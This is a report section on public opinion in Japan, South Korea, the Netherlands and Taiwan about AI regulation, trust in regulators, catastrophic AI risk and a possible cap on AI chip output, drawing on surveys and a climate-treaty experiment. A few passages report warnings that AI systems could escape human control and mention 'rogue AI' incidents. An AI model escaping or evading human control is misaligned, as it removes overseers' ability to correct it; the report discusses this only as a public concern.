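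If young Japanese keep worrying about AI as they get older, concern in Japan could exceed the current level in the Netherlands. If they are reacting to a bad year for graduates, the change might reverse. Telling these two possibilities apart requires several surveys of the same generation, and Pew's series is still short.

It is harder to test whether hopes for national industry explain enthusiasm for AI. The three countries roughly fit this explanation, since South Korea depends most on chips and is the most excited about AI. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of the chip industry from their other differences. Results from 2019 and 2020 also give some reason to doubt the explanation. Taiwan relied on chips more than any of the others, yet people there were no more positive about AI than people in Japan or India (67%), and less positive than people in Singapore (72%).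 Industrial hopes may have become more important since then, because AI chips have made Taiwanese and South Korean companies much richer. But most of the enthusiasm already existed, so these hopes would explain only an increase.

Wording affects the size of the numbers. The phrase "products and services" encourages people to think of things they might buy. Pew Research Center (2025) described AI to respondents as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". These harmless examples may have lowered the share of people who said they were concerned. A question about a computer that could outwit its makers would surely have produced different answers. But everyone in the Pew survey heard the same description in translation, so it can't easily explain differences between countries, unless people in South Korea and the Netherlands understood the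 examples differently.

None of these explanations works very well alone. Age explains much of the variation within Japan and within the Netherlands, but almost none of the difference between the two countries. Question wording explains why South Koreans can appear optimistic in one poll and pessimistic in another, but not why they are more optimistic than the Dutch about AI products. People in several Asian countries do seem to have long been comfortable with new technology, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

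### What these feelings mean for a chip cap

If everyone who was mainly concerned in 2025 supported an output cap and everyone who was mainly excited opposed it, a majority would require the support of a third of the people in the middle in the Netherlands, two-fifths in Japan and more than half in South Korea. Concerned people alone would fall short of a majority in all three countries, and by the most in South Korea. Real voters won't divide so neatly, and many who are concerned would oppose a cap because of its cost.

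Fear of job losses is widespread in South Korea, but it may not make up the difference. A cap would slow automation somewhat by making computing scarcer, but respondents who expect job losses may prefer retraining, shorter hours or a tax on companies that replace staff. They might also conclude that South Korea should make more AI chips, so that the country earns something from a change it can't prevent. A cap would also threaten jobs at Samsung and SK Hynix within a few years, whereas Pew asked about the next 20 years.

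Concern about inequality is also an awkward basis for a cap. The largest AI companies could afford the higher chip prices more easily than small ones, and the extra money would go to the chipmakers. A South Korean who thinks AI will enrich the wealthy might expect the cap to do the same, unless the government taxed the extra profit and spent the revenue on something visible.

Enthusiasm for AI products may be a smaller obstacle to a cap on new chips than it looks. A cap wouldn't remove the AI services that people already use, and the 74% of South Koreans who find AI products exciting might hardly notice if the next version came out a year later. They would notice higher prices or limits on use. The questions about daily life, products and work didn't mention chips or any other limit on AI, so it is unknown how they would weigh those drawbacks against a slower loss of jobs.

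Dutch opinion looks the most favourable of the three to slowing AI down, though the difference is modest. About a third of Dutch adults are mainly concerned about AI, nearly half are nervous about AI products, and fewer than two in five think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A Dutch minister who proposed a slowdown would meet less enthusiasm for AI than a South Korean minister would, and so less opposition from that source. These figures don't show whether people who are nervous about AI products would accept lower sales at ASML.

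## Trust in government and support for regulation

Most people in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands want at least some rules for AI, but the three publics differ in whom they trust to enforce them. The Dutch trust both their own country and the European Union. South Koreans have moderate trust in their own country, the EU and the United States, while the Japanese are divided and often unsure. Trust matters more for a cap on chip output than for a labelling rule, because voters can see whether a video carries a label but can't check how many chips a foreign factory is making.

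### Trust at home and abroad

The table below gives answers to the trust question that Poushter and colleagues asked in early 2025. Each cell lists, in this order, the shares of people who had "a lot" or "some" trust, had little or none, and were not sure.

| Trust / distrust / not sure (%) | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 68 / 21 / 11 | 41 / 39 / 21 | 55 / 29 / 15 |
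| European Union | 68 / 23 / 9 | 43 / 21 / 37 | 53 / 24 / 24 |
| United States | 35 / 56 / 9 | 41 / 32 / 27 | 58 / 26 / 16 |
| China | 25 / 65 / 10 | 7 / 73 / 20 | 21 / 62 / 17 |

Of the nine EU members in the survey, only Germany (71%) trusted the EU more than the Netherlands did. Among Dutch people, 85% of those on the left and 61% of those on the right trusted the EU on AI, as did 60% of those with a favourable view of the Party for Freedom, a right-wing populist party hostile to the EU. A Dutch government that acted through the EU would therefore start with majority trust across most of the political spectrum.

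The shares of South Koreans who trust their own country, the EU and the United States are too close to rank with a sample of about 1,000. The shares of Japanese people who trust and distrust their own country are also too close to separate. Among people who gave an opinion, 76% of the Dutch, 65% of South Koreans and 51% of the Japanese trusted their own country, so people without an opinion explain only part of Japan's low figure.

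Politics at the time may have affected the answers. Pew found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most countries. In South Korea, parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 for declaring martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, while Pew's survey was still under way in some countries. All three countries have changed leaders since then, so the figures for "own country" partly reflect opinions of previous governments.

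Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's report, asked a similar question in March and April 2025. In Japan, 32% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the second-lowest share of 30 countries after the United States. The share was 46% in South Korea and 48% in the Netherlands, against an average of 54%. The three countries rank in the same order as in Pew's survey, but the Dutch figure is 20 points lower than Pew's, while the Japanese and South Korean figures are each nine points lower.

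The two surveys overlapped in time, so events can't easily explain the Dutch gap. Pew asked about the country and Ipsos about the government, and Dutch respondents might trust the courts and the privacy regulator more than the cabinet. The Dutch also have a recent reason to distrust ministers' use of algorithms. The tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over this in 2021. Differences between phone samples and online panels may also explain some of the gap.

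People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI seems to depend more on whether they like that power than on what they know about its rules. Poushter and colleagues found that people who liked the EU, the United States or China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, for example, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

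The 2025 figures for the United States may be out of date. Schulman and colleagues report that global views of the country worsened in 2025, and that by spring 2026 people in many countries viewed China more positively. South Koreans had trusted the United States more than the Dutch had, so their trust could have fallen further. Since Pew's interviews, American tariffs have hit South Korean exporters, and in September 2025 immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant in Georgia.

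Pew asked about regulators again in 2026, but in far fewer places. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the survey covered 12 countries and regions. Seven were middle-income countries, so at most five were rich. The News International reports that a median of 43% in those seven trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Neither outlet gives figures for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. China's lead in the middle-income countries is a poor guide to opinion in Japan, where only 7% trusted China in 2025.

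### What people mean by regulation

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands already have AI laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages AI research and use, and includes no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on AI-generated content, human oversight of systems used in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring, and risk management for the most powerful models. The Netherlands applies the EU's AI Act, which bans a few uses and imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. None of these laws limits how many AI chips companies may make.

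Pollsters often leave "regulation" undefined, so a respondent who supports it may have any of these rules in mind, or none. When pollsters do define it, they usually mean something far milder than a cap.

| Question | Meaning of regulation | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2025) | Undefined | 68% | 41% | 55% |
| Trust government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, 2025) | Undefined | 48% | 32% | 46% |
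| AI products should have to disclose that they use AI (Ipsos, 2026) | Labels | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| Regulation more important than advances in science and medicine (Ipsos for Google, 2025) | Protecting industries from AI | Not asked | 33% | 30% |

Disclosure is the most popular measure in the table and the easiest to support, because labels cost companies very little and customers nothing. South Korea's 84% support shows that people who are excited about AI products can still want rules for them. Some of that support may come from anger over sexual deepfakes, which became a national scandal there in 2024. South Koreans who want all fake videos labelled can still want Samsung to sell as many memory chips as possible.

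Japan's 68% is lower, but it probably doesn't reflect much opposition to labels. Japanese respondents tend to agree less with many statements about AI, whether or not the statements favour regulation. In the same Ipsos survey, they were also comparatively unlikely to agree that AI products made them nervous. In another Ipsos poll, about AI companions, 18% of them answered "don't know", the highest share of any country and nearly double the average.

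The last question in the table comes from an online poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google in September and October 2025. Respondents chose between using AI to advance science, medicine and other fields and using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Across the 21 countries, 58% chose the advances, compared with 70% in South Korea and 67% in Japan. This is compatible with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people prefer rules that protect safety to rules that promote innovation, because safety wasn't one of Ipsos's options. The result shows that regulation is much less appealing when people have to give up something attractive for it.

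Someone who picked regulation to protect industries might well oppose a cap, because a cap would hurt an industry.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Asked who should regulate AI, 76% wanted international law, 71% wanted industry and government to regulate together, and 69% wanted national governments to do it. Respondents could choose more than one option, and most seem to want both international and national regulation.

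These averages include countries such as India and Nigeria, where attitudes to AI are very different from those in Japan. In an earlier round of the study, published in 2023, about 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing laws were enough to make it safe to use. The Cabinet Office cited both figures when it presented its AI bill. Despite this strong demand for regulation, the law that followed had no fines.

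European surveys tend to ask about regulating AI in a particular setting, such as the workplace. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of EU citizens thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. An employer could satisfy most of them by telling staff what data its software collects. As with the disclosure question, the wording included no trade-offs, and workers who agreed might have no view on how powerful AI should become.

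Liability law and compulsory safety tests come closer to a cap. Liability law can make developers pay for the damage their models cause, and compulsory tests can delay a model's release. Either could reduce demand for chips if it made large models less profitable, though a developer might buy more chips to run the tests. Only a limit on AI development would have the same kind of purpose as a cap, and people who want labels or privacy rules don't necessarily support such a limit.

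### Does distrust make people want outside rules?

Low trust in a national government can raise or lower support for an international limit on AI. People who think their own ministers are incompetent or too close to industry may welcome international rules. They may instead doubt that anyone can control AI, and so see a limit as a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

There is some evidence that people in Japan trust foreign authorities more than their own. Among those with an opinion, 67% trusted the EU and 56% trusted the United States, compared with 51% who trusted Japan. But people with an opinion about the EU were probably better informed than average. It is also easy to trust a distant authority with little power over local companies.

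Trust in the EU matters more to people who live under its laws. Pew's figures show that in the member countries where people trust their own country least, trust in the EU is also among the lowest. If distrust at home made people turn to the EU, trust in it should be highest in those countries.

| Trust to regulate AI, 2025 (%) | Own country | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 |
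| Hungary | 56 | 56 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 |
| France | 47 | 47 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, where people's trust in their own country is ten points lower, their trust in the EU is about seven points lower. Greeks trust the EU 16 points more than they trust Greece, so outside rules can partly make up for distrust at home, but they still trust the EU less than any other member public in the survey does. Nine countries are a small sample, and national averages can't show what individuals think, but on this evidence publics that distrust one regulator mostly distrust the other.

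Within countries, too, people who were mainly excited about AI were generally more likely to trust each regulator than people who were mainly concerned. In all three chip-producing countries, the two groups differed widely in whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI.

| Trust own country to regulate AI, 2025 (%) | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI | 62 | 32 | 40 |
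| Equally concerned and excited | 68 | 42 | 55 |
| Mainly excited about AI | 85 | 52 | 66 |

This is awkward for supporters of a cap, because the people most likely to want one are the least likely to trust their government to run it. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group gives about 21% of adults in the Netherlands, 9% in Japan and 6% in South Korea who are mainly concerned about AI and also trust their own country to regulate it. A government would have to win over many people outside this group, by convincing either worried voters that it is competent or trusting voters that there is a danger.

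The table doesn't show whether worry reduces trust or distrust causes worry. Perhaps people worry about AI because they think nobody competent is in charge of it. If so, a regulator that did its job well would calm the public, which might weaken support for stricter measures.

Different levels of worry don't explain why the Dutch are more trusting than the Japanese. If Japan had the same mix of concerned and excited people as the Netherlands, and each group kept its current level of trust, Japanese trust would be about 39%, slightly below its actual level. Even mainly concerned Dutch people (62%) appear more trusting than mainly excited Japanese people (52%), although the sample included only about 160 of the latter and the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. Japanese distrust probably has more to do with institutions than with AI. Stanford HAI reports that employees in Japan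 and South Korea were also less confident than most in the Melbourne and KPMG survey that their own organisations governed AI responsibly.

In the 2023 figures, the Japanese public had little trust in its government but strongly supported regulation. Its low trust is still a bigger obstacle to a cap than that support suggests, because voters would lose income under a cap that other countries secretly broke, whereas they lose nothing if companies ignore a labelling law.

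### Who could supervise an international limit

Subtracting distrust from trust gives a rough measure of how each public would receive a foreign supervisor.

| Trust minus distrust, 2025 (points) | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | +45 | +22 | +29 |
| United States | −21 | +9 | +32 |
| China | −40 | −66 | −41 |

The EU is the only one of the three that more people trust than distrust in every country. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in favour of slowing AI development and promised to cooperate on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies, The News International reports. But the EU has no authority over factories in South Korea or Japan, and people who trust it to regulate chatbots would not necessarily let it count the chips SK Hynix makes.

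For the Dutch, the EU is clearly the best choice to lead a limit on ASML's sales. An American-led limit would start at a disadvantage, since 56% of Dutch adults distrust the United States on AI. Even on the right, only 42% are favourable to the United States, compared with 26% on the left. Dutch ministers decide on export licences for ASML's machines, so a European agreement would still need a national decision, but ministers could present that decision as part of a policy from an institution most voters trust.

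South Koreans would probably accept supervision by the United States or the EU, or by their own government under a shared agreement. American supervision has a weakness that Pew's question didn't cover, because Samsung and SK Hynix compete with an American company, Micron. If American inspectors told the two firms to produce less, South Korean voters might suspect the inspectors of helping Micron, and trust in the United States as a regulator of AI could then disappear quickly.

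The Japanese public has no obvious choice of AI supervisor. Japan, the EU and the United States are each trusted by about four in ten people, with between a fifth and a third or more unsure. Those who are unsure might follow politicians or newspapers they trust, so Japanese opinion on a supervisor is probably easier to change than Dutch opinion. A body that Japan had helped to design would have the best chance of winning public trust. The Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan led the G7 to voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI in 2023, is a modest precedent.

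None of the three publics would want China to supervise an output cap, but the cap might not work unless China accepted it too. Voters could perhaps tolerate China as a member of the agreement if foreign inspectors checked its factories. China would almost certainly demand inspections in return. Japanese voters, 73% of whom distrust China on AI, would then have to let Chinese officials, or at least a body in which China had a say, examine the output of Japanese companies.

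## Belief in catastrophic risk and support for slowing AI at a cost

Campaigners defend a cap on chip output mainly as protection against catastrophic risk, so it matters how many voters believe in that risk. Pollsters have rarely asked about it outside a few English-speaking countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, has two groups of questions about extinction from AI, one covering a single country and the other covering two.

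### Who thinks AI could be catastrophic

The best figures for Japan and South Korea are from October 2023, when the polling company Deltapoll surveyed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries for the British government. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, 56% of South Koreans agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. That was the highest share of the nine countries, and Germany's was the lowest at 40%, so Japan's was between the two. No more than 13% disagreed in any country.

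People can agree with that sentence without much fear of AI, because they can want governments to guard against something they think very unlikely. The mention of pandemics and nuclear war can also lead them to put AI in the same class. South Koreans agreed most often, yet more of them thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. In Japan, more people thought the risks were greater. The Japanese were also the least likely of the nine publics to want independent experts to test powerful AI (59%), which fits their tendency to agree less with most statements about AI.

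Deltapoll also found that more than half of respondents in nearly all of the nine countries were worried about humans losing control of AI. Public First's poll of June 2026 included Japan, but not South Korea or the Netherlands. GZERO Media reports that loss of control was among the most common fears across the poll's 15 countries, and that many people described AI "taking control". The United States, Canada, France, Britain and Germany had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, so views in Japan were less negative than in those five.

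The closest evidence for the Netherlands is a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, described in the group's own *Paper Summary*. Dutch and American participants answered an online questionnaire before and after seeing a news article or video about extinction from AI. The articles and videos raised awareness, especially among women and people with a bachelor's degree. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants could have guessed which answer the researchers had in mind. Because it tested media messages, it is also a poor guide to how many Dutch people believe in catastrophic risk from AI without prompting.

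Answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2026, pollsters asked Americans about extinction or the end of civilisation in at least three ways.

| What Americans had to do | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Pick, from a list of criticisms of AI companies, a "real risk" that their products end civilisation (Morning Consult, May) | 20 |
| Name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction (Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) | 34 |
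| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity as at least moderate (Public First for Politico, September) | 63 |

The first figure is from Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, and the last is from the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). The Existential Risk Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Some of the difference is due to timing, because AI was in the news much more in September than in May, but most of it probably comes from how the questions were asked. Respondents had to have already thought of AI to name it unprompted, while "moderate" could mean almost any probability. PauseAI lists a poll in which Britons put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, which some people would call moderate and others low.

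This makes South Korea's 56% look less impressive. Deltapoll also surveyed Americans in 2023, and at least 40% of them agreed with the extinction statement. In April 2023, only 12% of the Observatory's American sample named AI unprompted. If the same ratio held in South Korea, between 12% and 17% of South Koreans would have named AI. This is a very rough guess, because the Observatory's samples are small and the ratio could easily differ between countries. But it is probably closer than 56% is to the share of South Koreans who had catastrophic risk in mind before a pollster raised it.

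### Pausing, slowing and banning

There seems to be no published poll in any of the three countries on whether governments should pause, slow or ban advanced AI, or sign a treaty to do so. Japanese or Korean pollsters may have asked about this without attracting attention abroad. The related polls that exist are about control over AI companies.

In April 2025, researchers surveyed 6,961 people in six countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in all six opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted governments to decide when AI was safe, but to regulate only high-risk systems. Asked what regulation should protect, respondents in every country put human rights first. The Dutch ranked national security next, above economic well-being,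 while the Japanese did the reverse and were also among the keenest to protect innovation. The lost income from a cap on AI would therefore be harder to justify in Japan than in the Netherlands, where a minister might succeed in presenting the cap as a security measure.

The figures for slowing AI come from countries other than these four. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI systems could escape human control, which drew wide attention to catastrophic risk. A week later Public First asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States whether AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, or whether companies should build more powerful models for their benefits. Between 45% and 51% wanted a slowdown and between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az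 (2026).

Dutch opinion may well be similar, because the six results were within six points of each other and the Dutch trust regulators about as much as Germans do. Assuming the same of Japan would be riskier, and riskier still of South Korea, where people are much more enthusiastic about AI products.

Results in American polls depend heavily on the question. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop developing it.

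It is unclear whether the September warnings changed minds in Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, because no poll from these countries seems to have come out since. In the United States, the share of people naming AI unprompted has risen by ten points since December 2025. The margin of error on that rise is about seven points, so it was probably real but could have been small. The Observatory attributes it to faster AI progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI, both heavily covered. The older figures from Japan and South Korea could therefore be too low, but it is unclear by how much, because coverage there may have been lighter.

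More talk of extinction may not win people over. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The test predates the September warnings, and it measured what might mobilise people, not what they would accept.

Public First also asked Americans about slowing AI development. Sputnik reports that 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. Asked whether the United States should accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, 43% said yes and 37% preferred to take the risk and keep the lead, which reduced the cautious side's advantage from 17 points to six. Center for Data Innovation (2024) found a similar division in Britain over whether to develop AI responsibly even if China took the lead.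 An international cap would be easier to defend on this point because it is meant to hold rivals back as well.

There seems to be no published poll that asks whether governments should limit how many AI chips companies make. The closest question comes from the US, where *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans. Such a ban would reduce demand for South Korean memory and Taiwanese processors, much as a cap on chip production would reduce supply. But the paper averaged the answers with those on banning smarter-than-human AI and banning sentient robots, so the combined score can't show how many people object to the computing hardware itself.

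### What a price does to support

Climate researchers have measured the effect of cost more directly. In summer 2012, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about imaginary climate agreements. They published the results in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013). An earlier version, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), describes the survey design in detail.

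Each respondent saw four pairs of agreements and chose one from each pair. A computer picked the features of every agreement at random:

- the monthly cost to an average household, from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP (in the United States, $53 to $267)
- how countries would share the costs
- how many of 192 countries would take part (20, 80 or 160), and what share of emissions they produced
- who would monitor the agreement
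- the penalty for a country that missed its target

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary at random, agreements that cost 1% of GDP are on average the same in every other way as those that cost 0.5%. The effect of the higher cost is then simply a difference between two shares,

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{1\%} - \bar{Y}_{0.5\%}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the proportion of agreements at that cost which respondents chose.

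| Feature | Compared with | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1% of GDP | 0.5% | −10 |
| Cost of 2% of GDP | 0.5% | about −25 |
| 80 countries take part | 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part | 20 | +15 |
| Costs in proportion to emissions | Only rich countries pay | +5 to +7 |
| Medium penalty | No penalty | −2 |
| High penalty | No penalty | −5 |

Cost mattered most, and its effect was nearly linear. A low penalty made an agreement slightly more popular than no penalty, and people preferred an independent commission to governments that monitored themselves. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a Stanford press article about the published study, puts the gain from having 80 countries take part at about 15 points. The participation effect is therefore less certain than the cost effect.

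People might accept a much higher cost if more countries took part. Bechtel and Scheve calculated that Germans would accept an extra €92 a month, and Americans an extra $80, for an agreement with 160 countries instead of 20. Those amounts are about 1.2% and 0.75% of GDP, respectively.

Bechtel and Scheve tested two explanations for why people care how many countries join. The first was effectiveness. Having 160 countries instead of 20 raised support by 20 points among people who already favoured climate cooperation and by nine points among everyone else. The second was reciprocity, the habit of contributing when others do. Respondents played a game in which they could share a gift card with a stranger, and said how much they would give for each amount the stranger might give them. Those who matched the stranger's generosity most closely were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries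 as the rest.

Respondents could prefer one of two agreements without liking either, so they also rated their chance of voting for each one in a referendum. When asked in general terms, between 51% and 73% supported international cooperation on emissions "even if this involves significant costs". When they saw specific agreements with stated costs, only 32% to 45% gave ratings that leaned towards yes. The average drop across the four countries was 26 percentage points. Stating the monthly cost evidently reduces support much more than mentioning "significant costs" does.

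Changing the agreement's features recovered some of that support. Jordan reports that the changes turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the countries and raised American support from 29% to 47%. But Bechtel and Scheve warn that much of the improvement came from lower costs, and that a cheap agreement might do little for the climate.

Later findings about cost are mostly similar. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, the American experiment on paying for vaccination worldwide, found that support was seven points lower when the cost per household was $5 instead of $1. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) conclude from a review of climate research that people are sensitive to costs and that lawmakers know it.

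The experiments on AI, including Lundgren and Tallberg's, have not included the cost of slowing AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents' preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India, which the two researchers think may be due to a desire for technology-driven growth. Such growth is also important to Japan and South Korea.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, ran the AI experiment most like Bechtel and Scheve's. In summer 2024 they showed 45,135 people in six countries, including Japan, pairs of proposals for international AI governance, with between 40 and 160 participating countries. People strongly preferred broad participation, and they liked proposals with some means of enforcement. This suggests that the participation effect isn't limited to climate policy. However, the proposals dealt with matters such as user data,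 discrimination and autonomous weapons, and none would have shut down industrial production.

In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, about 60% of South Koreans wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI (Sacchi and Buzzelli 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*). Across the 11 countries, demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. A cap could divide these voters because it might both save jobs and destroy them.

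### An illustration from South Korea

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the 56% of South Koreans who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and pretends that all of them would support an output cap if it were free. That is generous, since the statement doesn't mention chips. In Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP lowered support by ten points, or 20 points for each 1% of GDP. If that holds from zero upwards, support at a cost of $c$ per cent of GDP is

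$$S = 56 + p - 20c$$

where $p$ is the gain from broad participation. Support falls to half when $c = (6 + p)/20$.

| Participation gain | Support at no cost | Cost at which support falls to 50% | Per household per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.30% of GDP | about $20 |
| 80 countries instead of 20 (+9) | 65% | 0.75% of GDP | about $50 |
| 160 countries instead of 20 (+15) | 71% | 1.05% of GDP | about $75 |

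The first row may be the fairest, because respondents who agreed to a "global" priority probably assumed that other countries would join. If so, adding a gain for participation would count the effect of their joining twice.

South Korea's chip exports were worth roughly 9% of its GDP in 2025. If prices didn't change, a cap that cut these exports by 3% would cost at most about 0.3% of GDP, enough to end the majority in the first row. An 11% cut would end the majority in the last row. The true loss would be smaller because chipmakers would also buy fewer foreign machines and materials.

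The result depends heavily on people without a view. At most 13% of South Koreans disagreed with the extinction statement, so at least 31% neither agreed nor disagreed or didn't know. If those people had split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, the starting figure would have been at least 71%, and support would have lasted up to a cost of about 1.1% of GDP, even with no participation gain. A poll that offered only "for" and "against" might therefore make a cap look much safer than one that also allowed "don't know".

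The climate experiment provides a check on the cost effect. Its agreements cost 1.5% of GDP on average, which the formula predicts would reduce support by 30 points, or about 22 after the average participation gain. The measured drop from general support to support for specific agreements was 26 points. The formula therefore fits the climate data reasonably well, but that doesn't guarantee it works for chips.

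### Why chips may differ from climate

Bechtel and Scheve told people what an agreement would cost their household. A cap would affect most households indirectly, through tax revenue, share prices and pension funds, and voters may mind that less than a higher energy bill. Workers in the industry would mind more. Bechtel and colleagues found that people employed in polluting industries were seven percentage points less likely to support climate cooperation. Even if one voter in 20 worked in the chip industry, a seven-point gap would lower national support by only about a third of a point.

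The number of countries that join may also matter less for an AI cap than for a climate treaty. Nearly every country produces emissions, but only a few can make advanced chips, so a cap with 160 members would be nearly worthless if China stayed out and built its own chips. Japanese voters could also reasonably doubt a cap that the United States hadn't joined, since most Japanese respondents to Public First's poll still see it as the leading AI power (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

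People who already favoured climate cooperation were less put off by its cost and more swayed by broad participation. If fewer South Koreans or Japanese are convinced of catastrophic risk from AI than Europeans were of climate change in 2012, support for a cap would fall faster as the cost rose, and adding more countries would do less to restore it.

National differences seem a smaller problem, even though Bechtel and Scheve surveyed only Western countries. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, including Japan and South Korea. Across countries, support for climate policies depended on whether people thought the policies would work and be fair to poorer households, and on how they thought the policies would affect their own household. South Koreans might judge a cap the same way, but they would probably find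 it harder to tell whether fewer chips would prevent a catastrophe than whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions.

A cap might cost the producing countries very little if chip prices rose enough. A 10% cut leaves revenue unchanged if prices rise by 11%, and demand for AI chips has been strong enough to make that conceivable. Oil exporters limit production together because higher prices can make up for lower sales. If chip prices rose that much, AI companies and their customers, many of them American, would pay most of the cost, and a South Korean government could tell voters that SK Hynix was selling less memory for the same money. The argument would be weaker in the Netherlands and Japan, because chipmakers that had to limit output would have less reason to buy new machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron, whatever the price of chips.

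## What Taiwan's own surveys show

Neither the Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues nor the University of Queensland and KPMG's 17-country *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023) covered Taiwan, so most evidence about public opinion there comes from domestic surveys. The main ones dialled random landline and mobile numbers, so their samples are probably about as good as Pew's. Their questions were mostly about chatbots and everyday services.

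### Support for regulating AI

The Taiwan Network Information Center (TWNIC), the non-profit body that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, regularly surveys the public by phone. In June 2024 it found that over 73% of respondents favoured regulating AI and more than half supported government oversight, according to TWNIC's *Initial Success in Reducing the Digital Divide*. Middle-aged and older people tended to prefer government oversight. Those aged 18 to 29 were divided between government oversight, self-regulation by companies and leaving responsibility with users.

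TWNIC's *2025 Taiwan Internet Report* (2025) found that 82.7% of respondents supported legal regulation of generative AI, including 44.6% who strongly supported it. Interviews ran from 28 July to 1 September 2025. Support was above 80% in nearly every age and education group, and slightly higher among women (84.5%) than men (80.9%), though chance could explain most of that gap.

The 2025 figure comes from 1,891 internet users and excludes the roughly 11% of people TWNIC reached who don't use the internet. Even if none of them wanted regulation, support among all adults would be about 73% (0.8875 × 82.7%).

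The rise of 9.6 points in a year is less certain. Sampling error would account for only about three points, but the wording may also have changed, since TWNIC describes the 2024 question as being about "AI technology" and the 2025 one as being about generative AI. The cabinet also approved a draft AI law in late August 2025, during the phone interviews, and the news coverage may have made regulation seem more normal.

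TWNIC's figures have jumped before. In its *114 年數位近用研究報告摘要* (2025), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) explains that it went back to measuring household internet access itself because TWNIC's figure had dropped from 90.1% to 82.8% between 2019 and 2020, although both surveys combined landline and mobile samples. Hardly any households can have given up the internet that year. Given such swings, support for regulating AI in Taiwan is safest to read as "three-quarters or more", with no firm trend. A 2026 edition of TWNIC's survey doesn't seem to be out yet. The last one was released on 8 January 2026, according to TVBS News' *Over half in Taiwan unaware of online foreign influence risks* (2026), so the next may not appear until early 2027.

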